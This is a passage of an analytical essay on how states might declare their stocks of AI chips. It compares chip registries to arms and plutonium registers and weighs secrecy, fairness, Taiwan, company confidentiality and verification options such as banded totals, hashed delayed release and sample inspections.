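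*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would put the duty to declare on companies. Any organisation that owned or used thousands of advanced chips would declare them in confidence, perhaps through a registry of individual chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Parties would register clusters of chips within 120 days, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips together outside a monitored site.

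Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production. In most of them, declarations are a means of enforcing rules on AI. This makes them closer to the CFE treaty, which required states to report their tanks because it limited how many they could have, than to the UN Register. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals are still at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage".

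### What governments collect at home

EU rules adopted in 2024 require data centre operators to report to a European database. The rules apply to sites whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) require each site's name, owner and operator, and operators must also report on energy, water and waste heat. According to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024), officials must keep each site's figures confidential, and the Commission may publish only totals for each member state and for the EU.

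On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of respondents at about 1,400. The agency is taking comments until 26 January and plans to start the survey in 2027. In March it had launched voluntary pilot surveys, for which it identified 196 companies and prepared questions about servers as well as electricity (EIA, 2026). *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, credits a request from two senators for the decision to make the survey mandatory.

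The United States is preparing other reporting rules. Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the EIA to add computing sites to one of its existing forms, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*. Federal regulators have also approved a proposal for utilities to report customers that draw 50 megawatts or more.

China's National Data Administration publishes national totals, so some part of the government presumably gathers figures from operators or local authorities.

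Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the American survey would cover clusters as small as about 1,000 H100s, and the European rules would cover clusters as small as about 500. Many of the data centres covered hold no AI chips, and electricity use alone doesn't show which chips a building contains, but a government could use either scheme to find out whom to ask.

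### What the US and China have discussed

American and Chinese leaders met three times in 2026. They signed nothing on AI at their May talks, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), and chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped in September. That month the two governments held their first AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

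Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). They also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work.

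None of the outcomes in these accounts includes a declaration of compute. Chips came up as a trade dispute. The United States tightened export limits on advanced AI chips to China just before the November meeting, and Scott (2026), in *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit*, thought the dispute might overshadow the meeting.

### Secrecy

Declaring a total for AI chips helps an enemy less than declaring a total for missiles, because running chips doesn't use them up.

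Rivals can already estimate much of a state's AI compute. Large data centres need cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. Sales records and company documents provide further evidence. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners.

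China would therefore give up more secrecy by declaring its stock than the United States would, just as poor or secretive states give up more by declaring their weapons. China also has its own reason to hesitate, since Washington might take a high figure as a sign that smuggling had succeeded and tighten its export controls, or take a low figure as a sign that the controls were working and keep them. A single total in computing power is safer for China than a list of chip models, because it doesn't show how many chips came from abroad.

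The location of AI compute is more sensitive than its quantity. Baker and colleagues concede that an adversary could use declarations to choose military targets, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. This comparison somewhat understates the risk to data centres, because both countries had nuclear forces that could survive an attack on those bases, whereas a bombed data centre is lost. However, a state can declare its national total without giving locations. Researchers can also find many of the largest sites from building permits and company documents.

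How the chips are used is even more sensitive. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a declaration of use would include a company's models and training code, and special hardware would check it without exposing the contents. A declaration of chip stocks could leave this information out.

Military data centres are the hardest case. The EU exempts sites that serve only defence and civil protection, according to the law firm Philip Lee. If a chip register did the same, a government could hide chips by assigning them to the armed forces. Governments could instead include military chips in their national totals without listing them separately, which would reveal little as long as they were a small share. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a more elaborate option, in which military sites could stay disconnected from outside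 networks and release only short statements of compliance that others could verify.

The security argument for secrecy is therefore about as weak for a national total of chips as it is for the tanks of a large power at peace. It is much stronger for a list of sites. But most states gained nothing by declaring their tanks, so even a weak reason was enough to keep them from doing it.

### Fairness

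A register that covered only chip transfers would expose importers more than producers, as the arms Register does, but the importers would include the United States. China, with its growing chip industry, would reveal much less, so the United States would have grounds to make the same complaint that Arab states made about the arms Register. As factories in Arizona take over more production, the United States will be able to leave more of its chips out of such a register, so its reason to accept equal reporting of imports and domestic production is strongest now.

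Host countries might object for a different reason, that declarations could overstate their own AI power. If Malaysia declared every AI chip on its territory, it would look like a considerable AI power, even though foreign companies own and use many of those chips. It would help to list foreign-owned chips separately, as the plutonium guidelines do with foreign-owned plutonium.

Importers may also suspect that a register is a way to enforce American export controls. Russia's complaint about embargoes and the arms Register would be much more convincing if made about a chip register, because one of the first uses of the data would probably be to find smuggled chips. Unfairness seems to have been a minor cause of falling participation in the arms Register, but it could affect whether countries join a new chip register.

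### Taiwan, export controls and other demands

Taiwan would be a bigger problem for a chip register than for the arms Register, where it appeared only as an importer. TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Leaving Taiwan out, as Chalmers and Greene advised for arms, would omit the main exporter. But if other governments listed Taiwan as the origin of their chips, China might withdraw, as it did from the arms Register in 1998.

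Governments could record which factory made a chip instead of which country it came from. They could also list Taiwan as a customs territory, as the World Trade Organization does. Declaring stocks avoids most of the difficulty because, like the UN form for military holdings, it needs no column for a partner state. Governments would still have to settle whether Taiwan declares its own chips, and under what name.

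The most obvious trade would involve export controls. China could demand access to better chips in return for declaring its compute. The United States might refuse, because it could end up supplying the compute it wanted China to declare.

Other demands could also delay a declaration. Baker's hypothetical treaty covers chipmaking machines as well as chips. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations would rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 for which they give a figure of roughly 4 × 10²⁴. A government that refused to exchange chip totals without a ban on training above that limit would be in much the same position as Egypt in 1997 over nuclear weapons.

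Offering states something in return for declaring can also help, as limits on other states' tanks did in the CFE treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure. A declaration with no such benefits attached is easier to negotiate but gives states less reason to comply. I suspect a modest trade, such as states exchanging their compute figures, has a better chance than one that depends on settling export controls first.

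### Data that belong to companies

Companies own most accelerators, so a government would need legal power to make them report their holdings. Either the European rules or the American survey could provide a model, though neither was designed for this.

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the US government could cover most of its national stock with a few requests. Shavit points out that data-centre operators, who buy most of these chips, are well placed to keep track of them. A company that rents out data-centre space may not know what its tenants have installed, so the law would have to cover the tenants too. Counting chips by territory is easier to enforce than counting them by ownership, because a government has more power over a building at home than over its companies' chips abroad. Countries with few or no accelerators could send a nil report, though judging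 by the Register, many would stop doing so.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. The European data centre association EUDCA complains that one EU law requires member states to make operators publish information about individual sites, while another treats such information as confidential. After the Commission raised commercial confidentiality, Papaevangelou asked it for site-level data with the names removed. In the United States, lawmakers in more than a dozen states have proposed banning agreements that stop local officials from disclosing data-centre plans. Only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure by August (Miller 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*).

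A national total hides each company's share only if enough companies own accelerators. If two companies own all the accelerators in a country, each can subtract its own from the total and learn how many the other has. The United States and China have enough large owners to avoid this, but many smaller countries do not.

Passing a law is therefore a greater burden than compiling the declarations. Once the law is in place, the yearly work should be modest, and governments that regulate data centres for their electricity use will already have done part of it, though they may still not share the results.

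### Ways to make declarations acceptable

Some of the options below come from researchers who have written about AI agreements. The others are inferences from the arms and plutonium records.

| Design choice | Origin | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks and transfers equal from the start | Inference, though most proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare track both existing and new chips | The Register's failure to upgrade stocks later |
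| National production before stocks | Inference | Proposals to the Register's expert groups |
| Totals in bands | Inference | Plutonium rounded to 100 kilograms |
| Delayed release | Inference, using Shavit's method for training records | Late publication of some plutonium figures |
| Exchange among a few states first | Scher and colleagues | Vienna Document |
| Outside checks | Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues and others | CFE inspections |

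**Equal status.** A chip register that began with transfers might never add stocks on equal terms, as the arms Register has not in 34 years. If a register covered both equally from the start, large producers might refuse to join, leaving no register at all. That was a real danger in 1991, when the aim was to include every UN member. The danger is smaller for chips, because a few countries hold most of them and could agree on terms among themselves.

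The idea of declaring production first failed in the Register's expert groups, but it makes more sense for chips, because the stock is growing so fast that recent sales make up most of it. Chips also come from few factories, which would make the figures easier for other governments to check. But China has the most home production to reveal, so it has the most reason to object. Production data also don't show where the chips end up.

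A government could declare its stock in bands, such as 1 to 2 million or 2 to 4 million H100-equivalents, instead of giving an exact number. If its stock grew 2.5 times a year, it would move up at least one band every year, so rivals would see the growth. A band is useful only if it is narrower than what outsiders can already work out. ChinaTalk's ranges for chips on Chinese soil add up to between about 1.1 and 3 million, so Washington would learn nothing from a band of 1 to 4 million, while a band of 1 to 2 million would rule out the higher estimates. But bands can also hide large changes, since a country could grow by 86 per cent, from 1.05 to 1.95 million, and stay in the same band.

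**Delayed release.** Shavit suggests that AI developers hand over a hash of their training records first and reveal the records later, inside a computer cluster that both sides trust. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the string, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. A government could publish a hash of its chip total now and the total two years later, so it couldn't change the number to fit what others had discovered in the meantime. It would have to add a long random string to the total before hashing it, or a computer could try every plausible total and find the match within minutes.

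Delay would make a declaration of chips less useful than a declaration of tanks. If a stock grows 2.5-fold each year, a two-year-old figure equals only 16 per cent of the current stock. It could help rivals judge whether a government had been honest, but it would give them little warning of a build-up. The government could also refuse to reveal the number when it was due.

Countries could start by declaring compute to a small group. Scher and colleagues' staged plan includes voluntary disclosure of data-centre numbers, first between two countries and later among more. The European experience supports this, since Russia gave other governments figures it would not publish. Two countries would also cover a far larger share of the world's compute than of its weapons. By Epoch AI's estimates, an exchange between the United States and China could cover roughly four-fifths of the compute sold since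 2022. The AI dialogue they began in September would be a natural place to try such an exchange, though neither has announced plans to do so.

An exchange between only two governments would miss the chips that Chinese companies use in third countries. The public and other governments would learn nothing from it unless the two sides later agreed to publish. It could also end if relations worsened, as Russia's exchange with its neighbours did.

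**Outside checks.** Inspectors can test whether declared chips exist by checking a small random sample. If 1 per cent of the chips on a list were missing, a check of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites nuclear inspections, which allow a limited number of tightly structured visits, as a precedent for data centres. The inspectors it describes would read chip identifiers and activity logs. Checking a declaration of stocks would require only the identifiers, and leaving out the logs would protect the company's secrets.

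As with tanks, checking a sample of the declared chips can't show that a country has no others. Governments could partly solve this problem for chips if they knew how many the factories had made, because they could subtract the declared and retired ones to see how many were missing. This would require access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. On public information alone, Koopmanschap and Barten think that perhaps a million would be unaccounted for. They also say that nobody could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried to conceal them.

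Chips might eventually report their general location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. Governments could then check a declaration with fewer visits, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that secure enough versions were at least two years away. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, but warn that these may become an obstacle before the technical limits do. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control would suggest the same.
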